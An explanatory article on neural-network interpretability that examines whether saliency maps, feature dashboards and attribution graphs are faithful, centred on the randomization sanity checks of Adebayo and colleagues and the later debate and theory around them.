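# Do pictures of neural network internals deserve the belief they produce? Saliency maps, feature dashboards, attribution graphs and the comparison with brain images

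## What do heatmaps, feature dashboards and attribution graphs show?

Interpretability research tries to work out how a neural network turns its input into its output, and its findings often reach other people as pictures. A saliency map, or heatmap, colours each part of an input by how much it mattered to the output, according to a particular method. A feature dashboard is a page about one internal component of a model, including the examples that activate it most. An attribution graph shows which components influenced which others while a model answered one prompt. How much belief such pictures deserve has been an open question since at least 2018, when Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some convincing heatmaps barely change after random numbers replace everything the network has learned.

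### Weights, activations and class scores

A network works in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums through a simple function. The most common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write a whole network of this kind in one line:

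$$f(x) = W^{m}\,\phi\big(W^{m-1}\,\phi(\dots\phi(W^{1}x+b^{1})\dots)+b^{m-1}\big)+b^{m}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\phi$ is the ReLU, and the $W$s and $b$s are the weights (also called parameters). A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training data, so whatever the network has learned is stored in them.

Activations are the numbers each layer outputs for a particular input. They change with each input, while the weights stay fixed after training. A picture can vary from photograph to photograph simply because the photographs differ, even if it doesn't depend on the weights at all.

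The last layer of an image classifier outputs a number, called the class score, for each possible category. The network's answer is the category with the highest score. A language model similarly outputs a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

### A heatmap over a bird

Adebayo and colleagues feed test images to an image classifier called Inception v3, including a photograph of a junco, a small North American songbird. To draw a heatmap over the photograph, a researcher picks one class score, $S(x)$, and computes how much each pixel matters to it. There are several ways to define this. The simplest is the gradient, which is how fast the score would rise or fall if one input value changed by a tiny amount. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every pixel, and most of the other common methods modify it.

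| Method | Formula | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$ | Measures how sharply the score responds to a tiny change in each input value. |
| Gradient times input | $x \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$ | Multiplies each of those sensitivities by the input value itself. |
| Integrated Gradients | $(x-x_0) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla S\big(x_0+t\,(x-x_0)\big)\,dt$ | Averages the gradient, here written $\nabla S$, along a straight path from a blank baseline $x_0$ to the real input, then multiplies by the difference between the two. |
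| Guided Backpropagation | $R^{l}=\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1}>0]\;\mathbf{1}[f^{l}>0]\;R^{l+1}$ | Passes the gradient back layer by layer but sets its negative entries to zero at every ReLU. |
| Grad-CAM | $\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\big)$, with $\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$ | Adds up the grids of activations in the last convolutional layer, each weighted by its average gradient, and keeps the positive part. |
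| SmoothGrad | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}E(x+g_i)$ | Averages any map $E$ over $N$ copies of the input, each with random noise $g_i$ added. |

The sign $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. In the Guided Backpropagation row, $R^l$ is the signal passed back through layer $l$, and $f^l$ is the activation there. A convolutional layer slides the same small filters over the whole image. $A^k$ is the grid of activations from the $k$-th filter, and $Z$ is the number of positions in the grid. Grad-CAM maps are coarse, so some researchers multiply them by a Guided Backpropagation map to get finer detail. This is called Guided Grad-CAM.

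Different attribution methods can rank the same inputs differently, even for a simple model. If the score is $S = 3x_1 + 0.5x_2$ and the input is $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 10$, the gradient is $(3, 0.5)$, which makes the first input look six times as important as the second. Gradient times input gives $(3, 5)$, which ranks the second input higher. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero also gives $(3, 5)$, and these shares add up to the score of 8. Both rankings are valid, because the gradient measures how much a small change in each input would change the score, while gradient times input measures how much each input contributes to the current score. Wang and colleagues point out that the general problem has no unique solution, since one score has to be divided among thousands of pixels and there is no independent record of the right division. Designers therefore choose properties that a good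 method should have, such as shares that add up to the score, but these may still not be enough to make an explanation useful.

A heatmap's appearance also depends on choices about display. A colour photograph has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, and a common method keeps only the largest of the three gradients, ignoring sign. Adebayo and colleagues rescale their maps to run from −1 to 1 and draw them in two ways. One uses different colours for pixels that raised the score and pixels that lowered it. The other takes absolute values, which hides that difference, so two maps that differed only in the sign of every pixel would look identical.

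If a gradient map's bright pixels cluster on the junco's head, small changes to those pixels would move this score more than small changes elsewhere. Viewers will tend to draw a broader conclusion that the map doesn't support, that the network recognised the bird by its head. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), similarly says that saliency methods can point to influential regions of an image but do not reveal how the network represents those pixels or uses them in its later layers.

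### A dashboard for one feature

A neuron is one position in a network's list of activations. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, found that each concept is spread over many neurons and that each neuron is involved in many concepts. Researchers therefore describe the network using features instead of single neurons. A feature is a direction in the activations, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons, that researchers can treat as standing for one concept. Anthropic compares neurons to letters and features to words.

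The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that engineers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few active features out of a very large stock. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of these on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. If $x$ now stands for the activations at that layer, the autoencoder produces an approximation

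$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$, which is never negative, is how active that feature is. The training objective penalises both the error in the approximation and the total activity of the features, and the second penalty forces most of the $f_i$ to zero. The largest of the three autoencoders had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Its approximation is rough. It accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to a third or so of what happens at that layer may appear on no dashboard at all.

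The need to replace neurons with other units is less clear at the end of 2026 than it was in 2024. The standard explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated concepts is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, but Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what each neuron adds to the output rather than what makes it fire, and found that it added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, and argues that most neurons are readable without being converted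 into other units. inneratom-ai (2026) disputes this in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which measured 23 open models and found that larger ones need more neurons per token to keep their predictions nearly intact, though a smaller share of their total.

The best-known dashboard is an earlier one, for a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, one of 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Under a short label, the page shows snippets of text with each token shaded from white to orange according to how strongly the feature responds. Templeton and colleagues took these snippets from the 20 inputs that activated the feature most strongly, and put a larger random sample one click away. After seeing five snippets in a row that mention the bridge, with its name in orange, a viewer will naturally conclude that the feature is the model's concept of the Golden Gate Bridge.

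That holds for the strongest activations. Templeton and colleagues themselves report that weaker activations also occur on related tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes on their paper, warns that the feature's name gives a false sense of security, because most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. When Anthropic's researchers artificially turned the feature up and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. This shows that the feature can drive behaviour when turned up, which a page of snippets could not show. It does not show what the feature contributes at its usual, weaker levels.

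### A graph for one prompt

A dashboard doesn't show what a feature acts on. Attribution graphs add these connections, for one prompt at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". In their diagram, an arrow runs from a box labelled "Dallas" to one labelled "Texas", and arrows from "Texas" and "capital" lead towards "say Austin".

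Strictly speaking, the arrows belong to a replacement model, a more readable stand-in in which 30 million features take over the work of many of the original's neurons. The strength of an arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

or how active $s$ is on this prompt, times how strongly it connects to $t$. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a pruning program keeps the influential ones. With the default settings of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on method, pruning cuts the number of nodes to about a tenth and gives up 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes often remain. The researchers then label features by hand, mostly from their dashboards, and merge related ones into boxes. The tidy diagram at the end is, in the words of Lindsey and colleagues, one of several "highly distilled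 and subjectively determined simplifications".

A viewer will conclude that Haiku first worked out the state and then recalled its capital. This conclusion has good support for this prompt, because Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" ones, and replacing Texas's features with California's made the model answer "Sacramento". They also found that the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so the conclusion is incomplete. This prompt is among the roughly one in four they tried for which the graphs gave them satisfying insight, and they acknowledge that the published cases are a biased sample.

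Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has since shifted its main effort from reverse-engineering whole models to safety research that could be useful within 6 to 18 months.

### Plausible, faithful, and two questions to keep apart

An explanation is plausible if it looks right to a person, and faithful if it matches what the model computes. For example, an edge detector, which outlines sharp transitions in an image, will trace the bird in the junco image. The outline is a plausible explanation of the class score, but it cannot be faithful because no network was involved in making it. Adebayo and colleagues compared such outlines with real saliency maps and found some of them strikingly similar.

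A faithful heatmap can also look wrong. If a network had learned to identify juncos by the branches they sit on, the heatmap would highlight the branch, and a viewer might well blame the method. Anyone who picks methods by how sensible their pictures look will tend to reject that one. Barez and colleagues complain that the field often validates its methods by intuitive plausibility instead of rigorous testing.

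It is hard to check whether a picture of a model's internals is faithful to its computations. Templeton and colleagues say they lack rigorous methods for doing this with their features. Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms to their replacement model so that it exactly reproduces the original model's output on a given prompt, but they caution that the two may still use different mechanisms. To check for this, they disturb both models in the same way and compare the responses.

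A researcher can test whether any of these pictures depends on what the model learned, without looking at the picture, by randomizing the weights, running the method again and measuring the change. If the picture does not depend on the learned weights, it provides no information about what training put into the network. The problem is not confined to heatmaps. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) list several families of method, including sparse autoencoders, that can produce plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights. Dependence on the learned weights is a low bar, since a picture that meets it may still be unfaithful in other ways.

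The other question is whether the picture makes people believe more than the evidence supports. Answering it takes an experiment on viewers, such as giving one group a claim with the picture and another group the same claim without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps with one another and did not test what anyone believed after seeing them. Psychologists have run this kind of experiment with brain images.

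Either problem can occur without the other. The table runs the junco heatmap through the four combinations, with invented viewers.

| | The viewer believes more than the evidence supports | The viewer believes only what the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| **The map depends on the learned weights** | A gradient map is bright on the head. The viewer concludes that the network knows juncos by their heads and will get the next one right. | The viewer of the same map concludes that small changes to the head would move this one score the most. |
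| **The map does not depend on the learned weights** | A Guided Backpropagation map traces the feathers. The viewer concludes that the network has learned what a junco's plumage looks like. | The viewer knows that an untrained network would give nearly the same map, and learns from it only where the photograph has edges. |

A better saliency method would move a case from the bottom row to the top row, but it would not by itself help the viewers in the left-hand column.

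## Can a saliency map look right when the model's weights are random?

Several popular methods can produce a saliency map that looks right even when the model's weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues took a network that recognises the junco, a kind of bird, and replaced its weights with random numbers, so it could no longer recognise the bird. They then drew the heatmaps again. Some turned into noise, as they should. Others still showed the bird, and a person who saw only those could easily take them for explanations of a working model.

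If a heatmap barely changes when the model's weights are randomized, it can't help anyone debug the model, because a working model and a ruined one give nearly the same picture. A second test randomizes the training labels instead. Nobody knows what the correct explanation would look like, and much of the tests' appeal is that they don't require this knowledge. Both work on any explanation method, and other researchers have since run versions of them on features inside language models.

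### Replacing the weights from the top down

The main network in the study is Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Its top five guesses include the right answer about 94% of the time. The study also uses small networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. Some of these small networks are convolutional, and the rest are fully connected, meaning that each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. Both kinds classify about 99% of the MNIST test digits correctly.

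In the main procedure, called cascading randomization, Adebayo and colleagues started with the top layer, which outputs the class scores. They replaced its weights with random draws from a narrow bell curve around zero and redrew the map. Then they also randomized the next layer down, redrew the map, and continued until no learned weights were left. For Inception v3, they did this in 17 phases, one block of layers at a time. They repeated the experiments with random numbers from a uniform distribution and got the same results.

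Randomizing the top layer first tests whether a map depends on how the network combines features into a prediction. The lower layers detect edges and textures, and the upper layers use these to predict the class. When only the top layer is random, the prediction is worthless but the lower layers are still as trained, so a map that looks the same cannot depend on how the features were combined.

A variant of the test randomized a single layer and left the others trained, to show which layers a map depends on. The results agreed with those of the cascade.

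### Measuring how much a map has changed

The study warns against judging by eye whether two heatmaps are alike, so it also uses four numerical measures. Two are versions of the Spearman rank correlation, which sorts the pixels of each map from least to most important and compares the two orderings. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. The first version keeps the pixels' signs, so a pixel that lowered the class score ranks below one that had no effect. The second removes the signs before sorting.

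The other two measures come from image processing, and the study uses them only for photographs. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), slides a small window across both pictures and compares the brightness, contrast and pattern inside it. The fourth divides each picture into cells, records which way the edges run in each cell (a "histogram of oriented gradients", or HOG), and correlates the two records.

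To see how unrelated images score on these scales, the researchers compared gradient maps for 50 photographs with random noise. All four scores were within 0.002 of zero. They set no score above which two maps count as similar, and they judged whether a method passed or failed from the numbers and the pictures together.

### Which maps changed

| Method | As the weights become random | After training on shuffled labels | Verdict |
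|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changes substantially. | The map changes substantially. | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | The map changes. | The map changes and breaks into disconnected pieces. | Pass |
| Guided Backpropagation | The map stays nearly the same while the upper layers become random. | The map changes but still covers plausible parts of the object. | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | The map stays nearly the same, as with Guided Backpropagation. | The study gives no separate verdict in words. | Fail |
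| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | The outline of the object survives, but the signed rank correlation falls to about zero. | The signs change, but the object is still plainly visible. | Mixed |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map, which passes the randomization test, by a Guided Backpropagation map, which fails it. The product also fails, as one would expect, since Grad-CAM only brightens or dims whole regions and the fine detail that makes the picture convincing comes from Guided Backpropagation.

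Adebayo and colleagues also tested a medical image, an X-ray from a competition to estimate children's bone age. They compared the Guided Backpropagation map of a trained network with that of a network whose weights were all random. A viewer can't tell the two maps apart. A doctor who used such a map to check which parts of an X-ray the trained model relied on would learn nothing about the training.

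The conference paper slightly overstated its claim about Guided Backpropagation, saying that the map didn't change however much of the network was randomized. In a correction posted with their code, Adebayo and colleagues write that this is true only of the higher layers. Randomizing the lower layers does distort the map, though it still closely resembles the input image even when every weight is random. They left their overall conclusion unchanged, which seems fair, because the map of a bird photo still shows a bird even though the randomized network can't identify one.

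Grad-CAM passes the test less clearly than the table suggests. Measured by SSIM, its maps from damaged versions of Inception v3 stay about as close to the original as those of the two methods that fail. Grad-CAM maps are smooth blobs, and because SSIM compares small windows, it probably gives two smooth blobs a high score even if they lie in different places. Still, whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the measure used. Critics have since raised several objections to the test, but the basic observation that a damaged network can yield a convincing map does not depend on a precise threshold.

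### Training on shuffled labels

In the second test, the researchers randomly shuffled the labels in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained new networks on the result. A large enough network can memorise such data, and theirs reached more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled training set. On new images, the networks did no better than guessing, because the shuffled labels had no real relationship to the pictures.

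The researchers then drew maps for the same test images from the network trained on the correct labels and from the one trained on shuffled labels. A method that produces the same maps for both can't be explaining how images relate to labels. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a method produces the same explanation of a scan after the shuffle, that explanation doesn't depend on the link between the scan and the disease.

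This test catches a subtler problem than the first one. A network that has memorised random labels also has trained weights, so a heatmap could depend on the weights and still not reveal whether the model learned anything true. Guided Backpropagation gives the most worrying result. Its maps do change, but for a test image of a 0, the map from the network trained on random labels still gives positive importance to most of the digit, so someone checking the map could wrongly conclude that the model had learned to recognise it.

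### How absolute values hide a change of sign

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input give conflicting results in the weight test. The junco's outline remains visible after several blocks of Inception v3 have become random, and the rank correlation on absolute values stays high. But the signed rank correlation drops to about zero almost as soon as the top layers are random. By that measure, both methods change as much as the plain gradient, which passes the test.

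Both methods multiply something by the input, which is enough to explain the discrepancy. For example, we can multiply a row of six pixels, black except for two bright ones in the middle, by two nearly unrelated gradients (their rank correlation is 0.09).

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| First gradient | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
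| Second gradient | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Input × first gradient | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | −3.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Input × second gradient | 0 | 0 | −4.8 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

Both products are zero wherever the input is zero, so both maps light up the same two pixels. Their signs are opposite. According to the first map, pixel 3 raised the score and pixel 4 lowered it, and according to the second it was the other way round. The signed rank correlation between the two maps is −1. After taking absolute values, the maps become (0, 0, 4.0, 3.6, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 4.8, 4.5, 0, 0), and the rank correlation is +1. The two explanations contradict each other completely, and a viewer of the absolute-value picture sees no difference at all. (The exact −1 is an accident of these numbers. Over many random gradients the signed correlation averages out to zero.)

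Adebayo and colleagues also multiplied a single ImageNet photograph by two random vectors in turn, and found that the photograph dominated the product even when the vectors differed drastically. Real gradients tend to look like noise too, so a map that multiplies the input by the gradient may be mostly a copy of the input.

Black backgrounds make the effect larger. In *A Note About*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) calculated by how much for Integrated Gradients, a method they had both helped invent. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets an importance of exactly zero whatever the weights are. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, so two maps of the same digit agree perfectly on most of their pixels. In a simulation with two lists of random positive numbers, setting the same half of the positions to zero in both lists raised their rank correlation above 0.8.

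When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between the maps of the trained and the randomized network dropped sharply at the first step and then settled near 0.4. The remaining correlation is also an artefact, since multiplying the same digits by random vectors gives an average correlation of 0.42. This happens because a bright pixel tends to get a large product whatever it is multiplied by. With the signs left in, the correlation fell to 0.0.

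This exchange changed the study. An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), had made the much broader claim that networks with random weights give explanations similar to those of trained networks. It listed even the plain gradient among the methods whose explanations stayed remarkably consistent under heavy randomization. The later paper addresses the criticism, reports the signed correlation next to the absolute one, and finds that the gradient passes. The assessment of the gradient was reversed within a few months, and the choice of measure had a lot to do with it.

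Sundararajan and Taly argue that a careful display would show positive and negative importance in separate channels, and that rescaling each map to full brightness removes information about how large its values are. The values in an Integrated Gradients map add up to the difference between the class score for the image and the class score for the baseline. As the weights become random, this total shrinks towards zero, but the rescaled picture looks just as bright. Adebayo and colleagues reply that people can't usually see such a property in a heatmap, so it won't affect how they read one. Both can be right, because the numbers in the map change with the weights but the usual picture hides most of that change. Sundararajan and Taly write that how viewers interpret the difference still needs study.

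### A stray factor of one half

The study also works through the simplest possible model, a linear one, where the class score is $S(x) = w\cdot x$. The gradient is then $w$, the weights themselves, so the gradient method passes the weight test trivially. For Integrated Gradients the paper prints $(x-x_0)\odot w/2$, which is wrong by a factor of two. The slip comes from an extra $t$ inside the integral. The gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere along the path from the baseline $x_0$ to the input, so its average is simply $w$:

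$$E_{\mathrm{IG}}(x) = (x-x_0)\odot\int_0^1 w\,dt = (x-x_0)\odot w$$

The requirement that the shares add up, which Wang and colleagues call completeness, gives a quick check on the printed formula. In the earlier example, where $S = 3x_1 + 0.5x_2$ and the input is $(1, 10)$, the correct shares were 3 and 5, which add up to the score of 8. The printed formula gives 1.5 and 2.5, which add up to only 4.

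The error doesn't affect the argument, because halving every pixel value changes neither the ranking nor the rescaled picture. With random weights, the formula still gives the input multiplied by noise, which looks like a grainy copy of the photograph.

### Why an untrained filter draws edges

The convolutional layers are part of the explanation. Multiplication by the input can't fully explain the effect, since Guided Backpropagation doesn't multiply by the input and fails more badly. Adebayo and colleagues show the role of convolution with a tiny network that slides one small filter over an image, applies a ReLU, and adds up the results.

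A single row of pixels, dark on the left and bright on the right, shows how the filter works. In this example, the filter subtracts the left neighbour's brightness from the right neighbour's at each pixel. It skips the two end pixels because each lacks a neighbour.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter output | – | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | – |
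| ReLU | – | off | on | on | off | – |
| Gradient of the sum | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The ReLU is on only at pixels 3 and 4, so the network's output is $(x_4 - x_2) + (x_5 - x_3) = 8$. (Most software treats an output of exactly zero as off, and so does this example.) Raising pixel 4 or 5 increases this sum, raising pixel 2 or 3 decreases it, and pixels 1 and 6 don't affect it, so the gradient is $(0,-1,-1,1,1,0)$. It is nonzero only around the jump from 1 to 5, so the network's heatmap looks like a drawing of the edge.

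An arbitrary filter does something similar, which addresses the objection that the previous filter, though untrained, was chosen to find edges. Suppose the output is −2 times the left neighbour, plus 0.5 times the pixel itself, plus the right neighbour. It is negative on both flat stretches and positive at pixels 3 and 4. The gradient is $(0,-2,-1.5,1.5,1,0)$, which is nonzero at the same four pixels as before but has different values there.

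The general formula shows why. Write the filter as three weights $w_{-1}, w_0, w_1$, and let $a_i$ be 1 if the ReLU at pixel $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. Then

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = w_1 a_{i-1} + w_0 a_i + w_{-1} a_{i+1}$$

For a fixed filter, the gradient in this formula depends on the pixel values only through which of three neighbouring ReLUs are on. In a uniform region they are all on or all off, so the gradient is the same at every pixel and the map is flat. At an edge, some ReLUs can switch on or off, and the map changes with them. Some filters stay on across a given edge, so their gradients don't show it, but even the small MNIST network has 32 filters in its first layer, and some of them will usually switch.

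This helps explain why some saliency maps resemble the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two on photographs of a junco, an ear of corn and a wheaten terrier. The closest matches came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which also react least to random weights. When they blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced much the same maps as before. The researchers suggest that some saliency methods are in effect doing image processing that needs no training. People also expect the evidence for "bird" to be at the edges, so they can easily mistake an edge drawing for an explanation.

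The architecture of a convolutional network preserves much of an image's structure even when the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a simple classifier read MNIST digits from the activations of an untrained network with an error rate of only 2%. A heatmap that ignores the weights might therefore still carry some information about the architecture, though readers are rarely looking for that.

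### Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input

In the tiny network, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation give identical maps. The final step only adds its inputs, so the signals passed back through the ReLU are all positive and Guided Backpropagation has no negative ones to remove. In real networks, the output weights have both signs and the two methods behave very differently. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proved why.

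They consider a network with one convolutional layer and random weights. Cut the image into small overlapping patches $y_j$. Each filter $w_i$ fires on a patch if $w_i\cdot y_j$ is positive, and an output weight $V_{ij}$ connects that event to the class score. Up to a constant, the heatmap is

$$\sum_j \Big[\,\sum_i h(V_{ij})\; w_i\; \mathbf{1}[\,w_i\cdot y_j>0\,]\Big]_{\text{placed at patch } j}$$

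For the plain gradient, $h(V)$ is $V$. For Guided Backpropagation, $h(V)$ is $V$ when $V$ is positive and zero otherwise. At every patch, both methods add up the filters that fired there, each multiplied by $h(V_{ij})$.

The filters that fire on a patch all point to the same side as the patch does, even though their weights are random. For example, a two-pixel patch can be drawn as an arrow pointing right, and eight filters as arrows in evenly spaced directions, one of them also pointing right. Three filters fire, the one pointing right and its neighbours 45 degrees above and below. When the three are added together, their vertical parts cancel, leaving an arrow that points right. The sum recovers the patch's direction from filters that contain no information about it, because the patch determines which filters fire and are therefore included.

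The plain gradient multiplies each of those filters by a random output weight, which is as likely to be negative as positive. The contributions cancel on average, leaving only noise. Guided Backpropagation discards the contributions with negative weights, so the rest add up. Nie and colleagues prove that with enough filters the map is approximately the input image, whichever class score one starts from. The number needed is realistic. For filters that cover three by three pixels in three colours, at most about a thousand are needed to bring the error below 0.1.

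Their experiments support this. In a random convolutional network with 256 filters, Guided Backpropagation produced a recognisable picture of a tabby cat, while the plain gradient produced noise. In a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, both methods produced noise. Small filters make the recovery easy because reconstructing a patch of a few dozen values takes far fewer random vectors than reconstructing a whole photograph at once. Even a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units, given a smaller version of the cat picture, did worse than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

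The theorem covers only random weights, and training does change the map. The first layer of a trained network mostly responds to edges, so patches without edges tend to drop out, and higher layers filter out more. In VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, the map from the random version reproduced every fine detail of the photograph, while the map from the trained version kept the cat and lost much of the background. Nie and colleagues therefore call the trained network's result partial recovery. They also loaded the trained weights into the convolutional layers only, left the later layers random, and got almost the same map as from the fully trained network. Randomizing just the first layer made the map blurry. These results match the corrected version of Adebayo and colleagues' own claim, which is that the map depends somewhat on the lower layers and hardly at all on the upper ones, where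 the decision is formed.

A trained network can even change its answer while the map stays almost the same. Nie and colleagues slightly altered a photograph of a panda to fool VGG-16, and the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a lot, but the Guided Backpropagation map barely changed, so a viewer would have seen a panda as the explanation for "busby".

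### The same failure in other methods

Guided Backpropagation belongs to a family of methods that change the rules for passing a signal back through the network. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) applied the weight-randomization test to this family and found that Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (in the common variants), Deep Taylor Decomposition, PatternAttribution, Excitation Backpropagation, Deconvolution and RectGrad also fail. Of the methods tested, only DeepLIFT passed.

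The explanation it gives concerns methods that pass the signal back through matrices with no negative entries. Multiply enough of these together and the product approaches a matrix of rank 1, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single column. Take a layer that mixes two signals with the matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^4=\begin{pmatrix}41&40\\40&41\end{pmatrix}$$

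If the signal for one class starts as $(1,0)$ and the signal for another as $(0,1)$, four such layers turn them into $(41,40)$ and $(40,41)$, which produce practically the same heatmap. Randomizing the top layers only changes the starting signal, so it has almost no effect on the final heatmap.

The two theories explain different methods, but the maps those methods produce look alike. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, argue that the same mechanism produces both sets of maps. In their account, Guided Backpropagation, RectGrad, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and Deep Taylor Decomposition all remove negative terms as they pass a signal back through the network, and each removal turns the signal further towards the input. They measure this with the cosine of the angle between the map and the image, which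 is 1 when the two differ only in scale. For a random network with one hidden layer, they prove that the map approximates the input as long as the random weights favour no direction. Nie and colleagues needed the stronger assumption that the weights follow a bell curve.

Zheng and colleagues propose reading such a map as the part of the input that reaches the decision, instead of as a score for how much each pixel mattered. This is reasonable for a trained network. VGG-16, for example, filters out the background. But a random network also passes most of an image through its layers, and the map will accurately show that too. Under this reading, a clear picture of a junco means that the image of the bird passed through the network, which can happen even if the network has learned nothing about juncos.

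## Does failing a randomization test discredit a saliency method?

Failing a randomization test counts against a saliency method as a guide to what a model has learned, at least for the kind of model and image tested. Several research groups argue that the original conclusions went further than the experiments supported. They object to the choice of photographs, the similarity measure, and the idea that a network with random weights has nothing worth explaining.

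Adebayo and colleagues argue for rejecting a method based on its invariances, the changes to the model or the data that leave its maps the same. Every method has some, and an invariance matters only if it conflicts with what the user needs. Someone debugging a model needs a map that changes when the model breaks, but someone who only wants to crop photographs around the main object may not. So even by the original argument, failing the test rules out a method only for particular uses. Most of the dispute is about whether the experiments found the invariance at all.

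### One centred object makes every map look alike

An MNIST image contains only a digit on a black background. A trained network has to base its answer on the digit, and an untrained network also responds mainly to it. The maps for the two networks can therefore look alike even if the method describes both correctly. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, suspect that the same happens with ImageNet photographs, which often show a single object in the middle.

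They treat this as confounding. The task determines what the trained model learns, and it also determines which images the researchers test it on. To isolate the effect of training on the map $S$ for an image $x$, they average over the tasks $t$ that the image could belong to:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

Here $M_t$ is a model trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is an untrained one. The original test used only the natural task for each image, such as naming the digit. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial tasks for which they knew where a correct map should be bright.

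In the simplest experiment, the researchers deleted the bottom half of about 50% of the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell damaged digits from whole ones. Its Guided Backpropagation map looked clearly different from an untrained network's, even when the input was a whole digit. In another experiment, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits. They trained one network to name the digit and a second to name the added shape, both to 99% accuracy. Each network's map highlighted the object it was trained to name.

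In the third design, Yona and Greenfeld placed two small ImageNet photographs together, for example an espresso and a baboon, in random order. The correct label always came from a group of five classes that included espresso, never from the group that included baboon. After training, the network was correct about 77% of the time, and its map highlighted only the espresso. An untrained network's map highlighted both pictures, as did the map of a network that had learned ImageNet but not this task.

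An idealised example with a row of six image patches shows why the second object makes such a difference. A 1 means the map is bright at that patch.

| | One object, in patches 3 and 4 | Espresso in patches 1 and 2, baboon in patches 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 1 1 |
| Network trained to name the espresso | – | 1 1 0 0 0 0 |
| Network trained to name the single object | 0 0 1 1 0 0 | – |
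| Correlation between trained and untrained maps | 1 | 0.5 |

With one object, even a perfect method gets the worst possible score.

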